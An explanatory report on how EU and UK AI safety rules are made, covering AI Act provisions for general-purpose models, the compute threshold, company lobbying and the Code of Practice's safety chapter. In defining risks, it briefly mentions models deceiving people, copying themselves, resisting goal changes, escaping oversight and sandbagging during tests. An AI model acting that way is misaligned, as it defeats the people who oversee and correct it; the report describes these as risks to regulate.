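# Government AI safety frameworks in the UK and the European Union, and how companies have shaped them

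## How AI safety rules are made in the EU and the UK, and how companies take part

The European Union regulates AI safety through a binding law, the AI Act of 2024, which applies in all 27 member states. The United Kingdom has no general AI law. It relies on existing regulators, promises from companies, and the AI Security Institute (AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025), a government body that tests advanced models but is not a regulator. In both places, companies help write the rules that apply to them. It is difficult to tell how much of the text comes from companies, partly because much of their contact with officials leaves no public record.

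British officials use the term frontier AI for the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, though no statute defines it. The EU's AI Act uses the term general-purpose AI models for models that can perform many different tasks and that developers can build into many products. Under the Act, a provider is the company that develops a model or system and places it on the market. Providers of the most capable models have extra duties because of systemic risk, the Act's term for large-scale harm specific to models at that level. One example is loss of control, where an AI system acts outside human oversight and people cannot readily stop or correct it. To help decide which models belong in the most capable class, the Act sets a threshold of training compute, the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model.

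High-risk AI systems are a separate category with their own rules. They are either intended for sensitive areas that the Act lists, such as hiring or border control, or serve as safety parts of regulated products. A program that sorts job applications can be high-risk even if the model inside it is small and cheap.

### Laws, codes, standards and promises

A law binds everyone within its scope, whether or not they agreed to it, and a public authority can punish a breach. Under the EU's AI Act, the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for providers of general-purpose models, and national authorities enforce the rules for most high-risk systems.

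The Act states the duties of general-purpose AI providers in broad terms, and the Code of Practice of July 2025 describes steps that would meet them. Signing is voluntary, but the European Commission says that signatories will have less paperwork and more legal certainty than companies that prove compliance another way. The AI Office cannot fine a company for refusing to sign, though it can still pursue that company for breaking the Act. Article 56 of the Act (Springlex, 2024) also allows the Commission to approve a code and give it "general validity" throughout the Union, which would bring the code closer to law.

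Harmonised standards are technical documents that European standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. Under Article 40 of the Act, once the EU's Official Journal has published a standard's reference, a product that meets the standard is presumed to meet the legal requirements it covers. The Commission expects standards to supply the detailed specifications for high-risk systems, so the people who draft them decide much of what the Act's general wording requires of engineers, although the standards bodies have no enforcement role.

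No law enforces voluntary commitments. One example is the British government's 2023 white paper on AI, which set out five non-binding principles, including safety and accountability, and left existing regulators to apply them (IAPP, *Global AI Governance Law and Policy*, 2024). Company safety frameworks are also voluntary. In them, developers state which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if they find them. If a company breaks such a promise, ministers can do little more than complain in public or threaten to legislate.

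### From proposal to law

The Council of the EU's *The ordinary legislative procedure* describes how most EU laws are made. The Commission proposes a text. The European Parliament, whose elected members are called MEPs, and the Council, which represents the national governments, each examine the text and may amend it. In Parliament, committees do this work. In the Council, national experts handle the technical points and ambassadors handle the more political ones. The law passes only if Parliament and the Council adopt the same wording.

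Parliament and the Council usually reach their compromise in trilogues, informal meetings that the Commission also attends. In *Understanding trilogue*, Del Monte (2025) counts 973 of them in the 2019–2024 parliamentary term. The negotiators work from a four-column document, with one column for each institution's position and a fourth for the provisional compromise. Parliament's rules require its team to report back to the committee but do not provide for publishing what the negotiators discuss. The EU's court has criticised the lack of detailed, uniform minutes. A lobbyist who learns what the provisional compromise is can respond while negotiations continue, but most outsiders see only the result.

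Companies can intervene at every step, with the Commission before it publishes anything, with MEPs who table amendments, and with national governments, which carry their views into the Council. They can also intervene after adoption, because codes and standards come later, the Commission can revise the list of high-risk uses, and Parliament and the Council can reopen the law itself. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amended the AI Act and postponed its high-risk rules, began as a Commission proposal in November 2025. Parliament adopted its first-reading text on 16 June 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Position of the European Parliament adopted at first reading* (2026). The finished law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), is dated 8 July and appeared in the Official Journal on 24 July, about eight months after the proposal.

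In the UK, the government controls more of the process. A bill goes through five stages in each House of Parliament: first reading (a formality), second reading (a debate on principle), committee, report and third reading. The Houses then settle their differences and the monarch gives assent. Companies can answer a government consultation before any bill exists. If ministers publish a draft bill first, a parliamentary committee may take evidence on it, and the committee that later goes through the bill clause by clause can also hear witnesses. The Institute for Government's *The legislative process in parliament* notes that the government tables almost all the amendments that succeed in that committee. A company that wants different wording therefore does better to persuade the department than a backbencher. The House of Lords has looser rules, under which any member can take part in the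 committee stage and nobody selects which amendments the House may debate.

Ministers make the largest decision before all of this, when they choose whether to introduce a bill. If they don't, there are no clauses to compare and very few documents from which to work out who argued against it.

### Channels of influence

Companies sometimes try to shape the rules by making requests to policymakers. *Article by article, how Big Tech shaped the EU's roll-back* (2026), a study by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, two campaign groups that track corporate lobbying, describes one such request. When the Commission consulted on simplifying its digital laws, the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology lobby group, replied that companies should be able to rely on their "legitimate interest" as a legal basis for training AI on personal data. Trade associations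 such as CCIA let firms make requests jointly, and sometimes without being named. DigitalEurope, whose members include all the largest technology companies, made a similar request about AI training. Another association, Dot Europe, wrote to the government of Denmark, which held the Council's rotating presidency when the Commission published its proposal.

Companies also take part through private meetings, which leave less of a record. Varun Chandra, business adviser to Keir Starmer as prime minister, held 16 undisclosed meetings with the heads of large American technology companies between October 2024 and October 2025. The subjects included AI regulation and data centres, according to Eastern Eye's *Starmer adviser Varun Chandra met US tech firms in private talks*, which draws on Guardian reporting.

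Companies can also join, or work closely with, the bodies that draft the rules. Thirteen independent experts wrote the EU's Code of Practice with input from more than 1,000 interested parties, including model providers, according to *European Commission receives final version of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), a notice from Malta's data protection regulator, the IDPC. Since then, the companies that signed the Code have set up a Signatory Taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to work out how to apply it consistently.

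Companies can also shape the rules in two ways that involve no request. First, a company can publish its own policy, which officials then use as a model. Anthropic, an American developer, released a "responsible scaling policy" in September 2023. By March 2024, according to the IAPP, the British government was planning an update on developers' voluntary responsibilities, including "responsible capability scaling policies". The similar wording suggests borrowing, but it does not show how much of the substance the government adopted. Second, a company controls access to its models. AISI has no legal power to demand access, so what its researchers can examine before release, and for how long, depends on what the developer agrees to.

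### What the public record shows

Digital companies and their associations spent €97 million on lobbying the EU institutions in 2021, €113 million in 2023 and €151 million in 2025, according to Stieffatre's *Lobbying by major digital companies targeting EU legislation* (2025). Between 2023 and 2025, the number of full-time lobbyists rose from 699 to 890, according to Digital Watch's *Big Tech ramps up Brussels lobbying as EU considers easing digital rules*. Companies reported 378 lobbying meetings between January and June 2025, 232 with MEPs and 146 with the Commission, or about three every working day. Kroet's *Big Tech spending on Brussels lobbying hits record high, report claims* (2025) attributes €49 million of the 2025 total to ten organisations, including €10 million to Meta. TechCentral.ie (2025) reports 733 registered digital-industry groups, so the rest spend about €140,000 each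 on average.

All these figures come from one analysis by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl. The groups campaign against corporate influence, but they use data from the EU transparency register, in which lobbying organisations declare their own budgets. A more serious limit is that the totals cover all digital policy, including telecoms, consumer law and the rules for online platforms. The groups told MLex that AI was the most lobbied subject in the first half of 2025 (*Tech lobby's expenditure in EU hit record high*, 2025), but the amount spent on the AI Act cannot be separated from the totals. *From Big Tech to Big Pharma* (Freund, 2026) reports €73 million for technology in 2026, but this counts only companies with lobbying budgets above €1 million, so the lower figure is not evidence that spending collapsed.

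No comparable total exists for the UK, because its rules do not require lobbyists to declare what they spend. The government does publish a quarterly list for each department of the meetings that ministers and permanent secretaries (the most senior civil servants) hold with people outside government. Using these lists, Stacey and Milmo (2025) found in *Minister accused over surge in meetings with US big tech firms* that Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, met people from or close to the tech sector 28 times in six months, nearly 70% more often than his predecessor. Transparency International UK's *AI lobbying of ministers up eleven-fold since 2022* (2026) counts 42 AI-related contacts in 2022 and almost 500 in 2025. These figures also include contacts with Scottish ministers and members of the Scottish Parliament.

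The lists give much less detail about what anyone asked for. Transparency International UK's *Lobbying, Disclosure and Access to Government* (2026) found that descriptions of a meeting's purpose averaged 11 words in the second half of 2025, compared with 118 in Scotland's lobbying register. "To discuss the industrial strategy" was one of the most common. Ministers do not have to report emails, WhatsApp messages or impromptu phone calls. Special advisers, the political appointees who work alongside ministers, have to declare only their meetings with media executives, which is why none of Chandra's 16 meetings was listed.

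A separate statutory register covers only consultant lobbyists. Under the legal test given in the Office of the Registrar of Consultant Lobbyists' *Summary of investigation*, these are VAT-registered firms or individuals who communicate with a minister or permanent secretary on behalf of a paying client. A technology company's own public-affairs staff therefore never have to register. Transparency International UK estimates that at most 4% of the lobbyists in the meeting lists are on the register, but says that matching the lists to the register is too laborious for the estimate to be conclusive.

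In July 2026 the Ethics and Integrity Commission, an official standards watchdog, proposed a register of all lobbyists, including in-house staff, and monthly publication of meetings, including those of special advisers. It also suggested raising the maximum penalty from £7,500 to £75,000 (Spotlight on Corruption, *The lobbying review*, 2026). By October the Commission's chair was warning that momentum on standards reform had slowed (Ethics and Integrity Commission, *A trustworthy government must embrace openness*).

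### From matching text to evidence of influence

A trade association may ask for a clause in March and see it appear in a law in November without having caused it. Officials may have wanted the clause already, another industry may have asked for it too, or the association may have heard it was coming and requested what it expected to get. Large companies also make many requests, so an analyst who collects only the successful ones will find influence almost anywhere.

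A study by Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl compares the Commission's Digital Omnibus proposals with industry position papers. Its data protection examples show how hard it can be to trace a proposal to a particular company's lobbying. The Commission proposed letting companies refuse a person's request for their own data if the person "abuses" that right. Google had sent the German government a paper in August 2025 seeking a change to the same paragraph. However, Google wanted an exemption for requests that take disproportionate effort, which is a different test, and the German government was itself pressing the Commission for the change. Google may have influenced the German government, which may in turn have influenced the Commission, but the texts alone are not enough to establish this. On another change, to the rules on automated decisions, the two groups conclude that insurers'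 lobbying seems to have been decisive, although technology companies stand to gain.

Dated drafts are better evidence of a company's influence. If a company submits unusual wording between two drafts and a clause with that wording appears only in the second, coincidence is hard to believe, especially if nobody else had asked for it. Internal documents can be far stronger evidence than a resemblance between two texts. In a paper that surfaced in court, Google wrote that it had been "successful in slowing down and delaying" a planned EU privacy law, though lobbyists have some reason to exaggerate their results to their employers. The officials who drafted a law can explain why they changed a line, but they have reason to understate a company's influence, since few will want to admit that a company wrote the line for them. When a company's papers and an official's account agree despite these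 opposing incentives, the evidence is about the strongest available.

Academic research on regulatory capture, the process by which an industry comes to steer the bodies meant to oversee it, has to explain companies' failed requests as well as their successful ones. A company that asked for ten changes and got only the two that several governments also wanted has shown much less power than one that got a change everybody else opposed.

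## The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal regulated uses of AI, such as hiring, and had no chapter on general-purpose models. Parliament and the Council added one during the negotiations, according to *AI Act* (2025), a briefing from the European Parliament's research service. Companies spent much of 2022 and 2023 trying to narrow the model rules or keep them out of the law.

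In the adopted Act, these rules form Chapter V, and the chapters before it still deal with uses of AI. Chapter II bans a few practices, such as some forms of social scoring. Chapter III covers high-risk AI systems, whose providers must manage risks, document the system and make human oversight possible. Chapter IV requires only transparency, such as telling people that they are talking to a chatbot or that a deepfake is artificial. The Act sets almost no requirements for AI that fits none of these descriptions, such as a spam filter. The chapters can overlap. If a company builds a hiring tool on another company's language model, Chapter III applies to the provider of the tool and Chapter V to the provider of the model.

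### Why the first draft left models out

In a February 2020 white paper, the Commission proposed judging the risk of an AI application by its sector and intended use. *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act* (2023) traces this approach to the academic debates of the preceding years, which had focused on one type of automated system, and concludes that the 2021 draft did not fit the latest technology.

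A large language model has no single intended use, so it fits poorly into a law based on intended uses. GPT-3, which the American developer OpenAI released in 2020, could summarise, translate and answer questions, and customers built many different products on it. Under such a law, OpenAI would have had few duties until a customer turned GPT-3 into something like an exam-marking tool. The customer would then have been responsible for a model that it had not trained and could not inspect.

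The Council changed its position on general-purpose systems more than once. In November 2021 the Slovenian presidency proposed leaving them outside the Act unless somebody gave them a regulated use. By June 2022 the French presidency was proposing to cover systems that could serve high-risk purposes, but to exempt any provider that explicitly ruled out those purposes in its instructions. A provider would lose the exemption if it had "sufficient reasons" to think customers might misuse the system. In Parliament, a committee draft of April 2022 would have put text generators on the high-risk list if a reader could mistake their output for a human's.

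### What OpenAI asked for in 2022

In June 2022 three OpenAI employees met Commission officials in Brussels. *OpenAI Lobbied the E.U. to Water Down AI Regulation* (Perrigo, 2023) quotes the Commission's record of the meeting, which TIME obtained through a freedom of information request. The employees worried that the Act would treat general-purpose systems as high-risk by default. A Commission source told Perrigo that the employees did not say what good regulation should look like.

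Three months later, OpenAI sent Commission and Council officials a seven-page white paper that mainly criticised the misuse clause in the French text. OpenAI argued that a company that studied how people might misuse its system would acquire "sufficient reasons" to expect misuse and lose the exemption, while a company that never looked would keep it. This is a fair criticism of the drafting. OpenAI's replacement wording would have exempted any provider that excluded high-risk uses in its instructions, periodically assessed the possibility of misuse and took reasonable measures against it. OpenAI believed that its own practices already qualified it for the exemption, so the change would have protected that status. The Council kept the misuse clause in its negotiating position of December 2022, and the adopted Act contains neither version.

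OpenAI also objected to the clause on text generators in Parliament's committee draft, which could have made GPT-3 and the image generator DALL·E high-risk. It suggested relying instead on the Act's existing duty to disclose artificial content. On this point, the law did end up as OpenAI wanted. The text Parliament approved in June 2023 omitted the clause, the adopted high-risk list does not include it, and disclosure remains a separate, lighter duty.

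OpenAI also made two smaller requests about the high-risk rules. It wanted to be able to change a system for safety reasons without a new conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system must pass before sale. The adopted Act doesn't require a new assessment for changes that the provider planned for in its original one, but it has no general exception for safety improvements. OpenAI also wanted the hiring and education categories to exclude tools that only help a person draft a job description or an exam question. Lawmakers later added an exemption for systems that have no material effect on a decision. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, told Perrigo that the exemption "very much meets the wishes of OpenAI".

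OpenAI said it had sent the paper at the request of EU policymakers and that it supported the EU's goal of safe AI. Leufer said that the company boasted about its safety practices but refused when anyone proposed making them a legal minimum. Sarah Chander of European Digital Rights, another campaign group, said of the June 2023 text, "They got what they asked for."

Chander's verdict is too sweeping for the white paper as a whole, and Parliament's text was only its position for negotiations with the Council. OpenAI was also not the only company to make the requests that succeeded. Google and Microsoft, which has invested $13 billion in OpenAI, had both lobbied for the strictest duties to fall on companies that put AI to a high-risk use rather than on those that build general-purpose systems. The proposal most distinctive to OpenAI, its rewritten exemption, was not reflected in the law. The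 exemption for assistive tools is better evidence of OpenAI's influence, because the company described the problem with concrete examples before lawmakers added the text. But that evidence is only a resemblance and a sequence of dates, without any official's account of why the wording changed.

### The fight over foundation models

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, days before the Council settled its position. The Council would have applied some high-risk requirements to general-purpose systems, with the Commission working out the details later. Parliament settled its own position six months later, and it included duties for providers of what it called foundation models, powerful models trained on large quantities of data. Providers would have to assess risks, prevent the generation of illegal content and disclose their use of copyrighted training material, among other things. These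 duties were lighter than the high-risk requirements. An OpenAI spokesperson told Perrigo that the company had supported the separate category.

Other groups wanted stricter rules. In April 2023 more than fifty researchers and organisations, including the AI Now Institute and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, published a brief against exempting general-purpose AI. They argued that some harms originate in a model's training data and design, where companies further down the supply chain cannot correct them, and that developers should not escape responsibility with a standard disclaimer. The Council's exemption came close to allowing this. Associations of authors, musicians and publishers pressed for developers to disclose the works they had used for training.

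OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in May 2023 that the company might "cease operating" in Europe if it could not comply with the AI Act. He soon withdrew the remark. Earlier that month, he had told the US Congress that a government agency should license the most powerful AI systems. The company favoured oversight of the most capable systems but resisted rules that would have classed its existing products as high-risk.

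European executives objected more broadly. In June 2023 the leaders of companies such as Siemens, Airbus, Renault and Heineken signed an open letter, *Artificial Intelligence*, warning that Parliament's rules would drive companies and investment abroad. Most signatories ran businesses that would buy or adapt models, but a few built them, including Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, and all three founders of Mistral AI, a Paris start-up only months old. Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until 2022 and by then an adviser to Mistral, also signed.

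The signatories accepted safety tests before release, labels on AI-generated content and a duty of care in developing models, and wrote that these "must be enforced". But they opposed writing detailed rules for generative AI into law while so little was known about the risks. They wanted the law to state broad principles, and an expert EU body to apply and update them in dialogue with business.

As negotiators prepared for the final rounds, 15 trade associations led by CCIA Europe issued a *Joint industry call for a risk-based AI Act that truly fosters innovation* (2023) on 29 September. They wanted any rules on foundation models to cover only high-risk applications, not the "underlying technology as such". They also wanted the Act to avoid duplicating copyright law and to support open-source developers. Start-up associations argued in *European startup and AI associations call for an AI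 Act* that lawmakers should not write new provisions every time an application such as ChatGPT caught the public's attention.

That autumn Mistral and Aleph Alpha, a language-model developer from Heidelberg, lobbied their own governments against binding rules for models. Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, argued publicly that the Act should remain a product-safety law and regulate what companies built with a model. Both companies were much smaller than OpenAI or Google, so a fixed compliance cost would have been harder for them to bear. Their governments had their own reason to listen, since they wanted European developers that could compete with American ones.

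Spain, which then held the Council presidency, was working on a tiered compromise, with stricter duties for models of greater potential impact. By 10 November, France's opposition, backed by Germany and Italy, had put the whole law at risk, according to Euractiv (2023), a Brussels news outlet. On 18 November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a joint paper, *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023), proposing "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". Each developer would have to publish a model card, a document covering details such as the number of parameters, the intended use, known limitations, and the results of bias studies and security tests. An AI governance body could check the cards. Penalties could follow only after repeated, uncorrected breaches and a further impact assessment. The three governments also rejected any two-tier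 system that put heavier duties on some foundation models than on others.

A Parliament official told Euractiv that the paper was "a declaration of war". Three days earlier, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*, Brando Benifei, an Italian MEP leading the negotiations for Parliament, had said that the impasse might end if a future AI body and later Commission acts dealt with foundation models, but that he did not want to delegate the matter.

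The joint paper closely resembles the trade associations' statement. The governments wrote that the Act "regulates the application of AI and not the technology as such" seven weeks after CCIA Europe had used nearly the same words. The similarity could be a sign of lobbying, but the idea was also the basis of the Commission's original proposal, so the governments could have taken it from there. Mistral and Aleph Alpha had lobbied in Paris and Berlin, which makes company influence on the joint paper plausible, though the paper is not enough to establish how much those contacts mattered.

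### The deal of December 2023

The negotiators reached agreement late on 8 December 2023, after a trilogue that had begun two days earlier. The three governments lost on their main demands, since the Act sets binding duties for models and has two tiers. The trade associations lost on copyright. The Act requires a copyright policy and a public summary of training content, which is much closer to what rights holders had wanted.

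The opponents of model rules had more success in shaping how the duties would work. The Act states the duties in general terms and leaves the detail to a code of practice, which is close to what the executives had proposed in June. Unlike the codes in the joint paper, this one is backed by binding law. For the first year that the duties applied, the Commission could not fine providers. The three governments had also wanted a period without penalties, but they had proposed penalties after that only for repeated breaches. The adopted Act has no such condition, and the power to fine began on 2 August 2026. The Act also exempts open-source developers from some of the paperwork.

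### Duties for every provider: Articles 53 and 54

The rules in Chapter V apply to companies that place a general-purpose AI model on the EU market, wherever they are based. The Act defines such a model by its generality, which is hard to measure. The European Commission therefore uses a working test in its guidelines, which do not bind the courts. The Commission's *General FAQ* summarises the test as whether training took more than 10^23 FLOP and the model can generate language, or images or video from text. A model that passes can still fall outside the definition if it is good at only one narrow task, and one trained with less compute can still fall within it.

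Article 53 gives every provider four duties, set out in the European Commission's *Article 53*:

- keep technical documentation on how it trained and tested the model, and hand it to the AI Office or national authorities on request;
- give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its capabilities and limits and to meet their own duties under the Act;
- have a policy for complying with EU copyright law, which includes respecting a rights holder's formal refusal to allow the mining of its works;
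- publish a "sufficiently detailed" summary of the training content, using the AI Office's template.

A provider that neither follows a code of practice nor meets a harmonised standard must show the Commission that its own method of complying is adequate. Article 54 requires a provider based outside the EU to appoint a representative in the EU before releasing its model there.

Providers of open-source models do not have to keep the documentation for authorities, inform companies that build on the model or appoint a representative. The reasoning is that anyone can examine an open model directly. The exemption applies only if the licence allows people to use, modify and redistribute the model, and the provider publishes the parameters, including the weights (the numbers that training produces), along with information on the architecture and on how to use the model. According to the European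 Commission, a provider that charges for the model does not qualify. Even a qualifying provider still needs a copyright policy and a summary of training content, because published weights reveal very little about the training data. The exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

A company that adapts somebody else's model may also become a provider. The law firm Taylor Wessing, in its guide *Obligations on GPAI providers*, considered this likely for anyone who fine-tunes an existing model into a new one, although the Act does not state it explicitly. However, the Commission's guidelines treat the adapting company as a provider only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute, and it then has to document only its own changes. Very few companies that fine-tune a large model use close to that much compute.

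The Act may also cover some models that never go on sale. It excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release. But the Commission counts a model as on the market if a company uses it internally for processes that are essential to a service for others or that affect people's rights. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) warns companies against assuming that an in-house model is out of scope.

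### Extra duties for systemic risk: Articles 51, 52 and 55

*Article 55* (artificialintelligenceact.eu) puts four further duties on providers of models with systemic risk. They must evaluate the model using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make it behave dangerously. They must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level from the model's development, release or use. They must report serious incidents and possible remedies to the AI Office without undue delay. They must also protect the model and the physical infrastructure it runs on against cyberattack, because a thief who copies the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards.

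The Act does not specify how many tests are enough or what level of risk is acceptable. A provider could run a serious evaluation, find a dangerous capability and still disagree with the AI Office about whether the law allowed a release. The code of practice provides some of this detail.

These duties apply to models with systemic risk, which the European Commission's *Article 51* defines as those with "high impact capabilities" that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP has such capabilities. The Commission can also designate a model below that threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk* lists the factors the Commission must consider, including the number of parameters,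 the size or quality of the training data, and compute. The European Commission also mentions test results, the number of users and the tools a model can access.

Under Article 52, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notice can include arguments that the model is less capable than its compute suggests. The extra duties apply from the moment the model meets the threshold, even while the Commission considers these arguments. If the Commission accepts them, the duties end when it informs the provider. The Commission must also publish a list of models with systemic risk.

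### The compute threshold in numbers

Engineers estimate training compute with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens

Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the short pieces of text it learns from. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters afterwards takes about four more, for a total of about six.

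Suppose that a developer trains a model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (7 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is 63% of the threshold, so the law does not presume systemic risk. A model with 400 billion parameters, trained on the same data, is well above it:

6 × (4 × 10^11) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^25 FLOP

Both models are illustrations. The smaller one would exceed the threshold at the same size if its developer trained it on about 24 trillion tokens. The formula covers only the main training run, while the Act counts cumulative compute, including later fine-tuning and the generation of synthetic training data. A developer that ends its main run just under 10^25 may therefore exceed the threshold before release. For models that use only some of their parameters on each token, engineers count only those parameters, so a very large model can have a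 modest compute total.

Compute is useful as a legal test because a developer can estimate it before training starts, when nobody yet knows what the model will be able to do, and can plan for the duties in advance. But it is only an indirect measure of the capabilities and effects that the law is meant to address. As developers find more efficient methods, they can reach the same capabilities with less compute, so models that would have needed 10^25 FLOP in 2023 fall below the threshold. The threshold also excludes the computation a model uses to answer a question, although many recent models do better on hard problems when they have longer to work on them. Nor does it reflect how many people use a model, and a modest model with 100 million users may do more damage than a stronger one that hardly anybody uses. The Commission can designate models below the threshold, but it has to discover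 and assess them first, whereas providers of models above the threshold must notify it themselves.

The threshold can also cover too many models. Ordinary developers now use amounts of compute that only the leading companies could afford in 2023. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April, in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, that tens of models would probably exceed it within months. The extra duties could then apply to models well behind the most advanced ones, and a small AI Office would have to divide its attention among them.

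The Act's drafters expected this problem. Recital 111, part of the Act's explanatory preamble and also reproduced by Mishcon de Reya, calls the figure an "initial threshold". It says the Commission should adjust the threshold as algorithms and hardware improve, and supplement it with tests of capability. Article 51 requires the Commission to make these changes when necessary. It can use a delegated act, which amends details of a law without a full new legislative procedure.

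France and Germany have pressed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies (Bertuzzi, 2025). These governments and companies have allies whose main concern is safety. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher who has warned of catastrophic risks, supports revising the threshold. So do the independent experts who helped to draft the risk chapters of the code of practice, according to MLex's *Experts call for regular reviews, risk priorities for EU's code* (2025). A higher threshold would mean fewer regulated companies, but it would also let the AI Office concentrate on the most capable models. If the Commission raises it, the change alone will not show which argument persuaded officials.

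The Commission planned to brief national governments on an update in September 2025. An internal note from early 2026 listed a review of the threshold among that year's priorities and lowered the priority of work on the criteria for systemic risk, according to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026). In April, Bertuzzi found that the Commission had still not committed to a change. The Digital Omnibus amended much else in the Act but not the threshold, which is still 10^25 in the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

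## The EU Code of Practice for general-purpose AI

Lawmakers left the details of the AI Act's model rules to a code of practice, partly because time was short. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodger, 2025), a brief from a Brussels think tank, says European standards bodies may need up to three years to write technical standards, but the duties for providers began in August 2025. A code is also easier to revise than a law, and leaving the details for later suited both sides in the December 2023 negotiations.

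No EU legislation governs how the Commission should develop a code of practice, so it could decide whom to invite and which meetings they could attend. Both choices later drew complaints.

### Drafting, September 2024 to July 2025

In September 2024, the Commission appointed thirteen experts to chair four working groups and write the code. One group covered transparency and copyright. The other three wrote the safety rules under Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake, a former MEP. The roughly 1,000 participants included academics, model developers, safety experts, civil society organisations and national officials, according to DLA Piper's *European Union publishes its General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). They commented on each draft in writing and attended working group meetings. Model developers also had separate workshops with the chairs.

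The experts published the first draft on 14 November 2024 and the second on 19 December, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024). The third came in March 2025, nearly a month late. The final code followed on 10 July, although the Commission had meant to finish by May.

The code became less prescriptive during drafting. The second draft contained key performance indicators intended to make compliance measurable. The *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) dropped them and set out 16 commitments for providers of models with systemic risk, compared with ten in the final version.

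### The Safety and Security chapter, step by step

*Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, 2025) contains all ten commitments, which apply only to providers of models with systemic risk. The chairs assumed there would be five to 15 such companies, according to their statement in *Safety & Security Chapter*, an online copy from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk.

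A company that signs the chapter starts by writing a safety and security framework. In it, the company defines tiers of risk, describes the safeguards it will need at each tier, and estimates when one of its models will exceed the highest tier any of them has reached so far. The company must finish the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission about a model, and at least two weeks before release. It then has five business days to send the AI Office an unredacted copy. The company must review the framework every year, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate.

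The next step is to identify risks. Every signatory must assess four:

- **chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks**, where a model makes attacks or accidents with such materials much easier or more damaging;
- **loss of control**, for example because a model deceives people, copies itself or resists changes to its goals;
- **cyber offence**, where a model enables sophisticated attacks on a large scale, for example on critical infrastructure;
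- **harmful manipulation**, where a model helps somebody distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or of people who make high-stakes decisions.

A signatory must also look for other systemic risks to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights and society as a whole. The chapter gives examples to consider, including major accidents, discrimination and the concentration of power. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market and be able to spread at scale.

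For each risk it identifies, the company develops scenarios in which harm could occur, gathers background information, tests the model, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be. The tests must bring out the model's full capabilities. If a plausible attacker could fine-tune the model or connect it to other software, the testers must be able to do at least as much. They must also guard against sandbagging, in which a model performs worse than it could because it is being tested. The chapter suggests giving testers at least 20 business days for most risks.

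The company then decides whether the risks are acceptable, using criteria it writes itself within limits. For the four compulsory risks, it must use measurable tiers based on capabilities, with at least one tier above the model's current level. It must also leave a safety margin in case tests are wrong or safeguards fail.

Suppose a developer sets one biological risk tier at explaining textbook methods and a higher one at guiding a novice through work that normally needs a specialist. If a new model scores just below the higher tier, the safety margin may require the developer to treat the model as having reached it. The developer would then have to add that tier's safeguards and repeat the assessment before release, or hold the model back. However, the chapter sets no maximum level of risk, and another developer could define its tiers differently and release a very similar model.

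Safeguards include safety measures, which limit what users can do with the model, and security measures, which protect the model from theft. For safety, a company might filter dangerous material out of the training data, train the model to refuse some requests, or give access only to vetted users at first. Safety measures must withstand deliberate attempts to get around them. Security measures must at least address threats from insiders and from a criminal group of about ten experienced professionals with several months, up to €1 million and no existing access to the company. A model is exempt from the security commitment if a more capable one is already free to download, since a thief would gain very little by stealing the weaker model.

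Before release, the company writes a model report explaining why it considers the risks acceptable and what would change that judgment. The report includes the test results and at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test, so that officials can form their own view. The company must give the AI Office access to the report by the day of release. The office can allow a delay of up to 15 business days if the company is acting in good faith and provides an interim version. The chapter does not require the AI Office to approve a release. For its most capable models, a company must update the report at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed or it expects to release a more capable model in less than a month.

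The company must also make named people responsible for these tasks and give them enough staff, money and computing power. If something goes wrong, the deadline for a first report to the AI Office depends on the harm:

| Harm in which the model played a part | Deadline after the company learns of the model's role |
|---|---|
| Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days |
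| Serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the weights or a model copying itself out | 5 days |
| Death of a person | 10 days |
| Serious harm to health, property or the environment, or a breach of fundamental rights law | 15 days |

A reasonable suspicion that the model contributed to an incident is enough to trigger the duty. The company must update the AI Office at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and file a final report within 60 days of resolving it.

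Several of these duties are lighter for what the chapter calls a "similarly safe or safer model". A new model qualifies if it does no better on relevant benchmarks than a model that has already been through the process, and if the company can foresee no materially different way for it to cause harm. Models that were on the market before July 2025 can also be used for this comparison, even though they never went through the process.

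### What the code took from company frameworks

Much of this was already familiar to the leading developers. Anthropic's 2023 responsible scaling policy tied stronger safeguards to more dangerous capabilities, and other companies published similar documents after the British government asked for them. The code's tiers, the safeguards for each tier and the promise not to proceed until the risks are acceptable all follow this model. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, wrote that the third draft's direction "largely draws on companies existing safety and security practices" and on voluntary international commitments.

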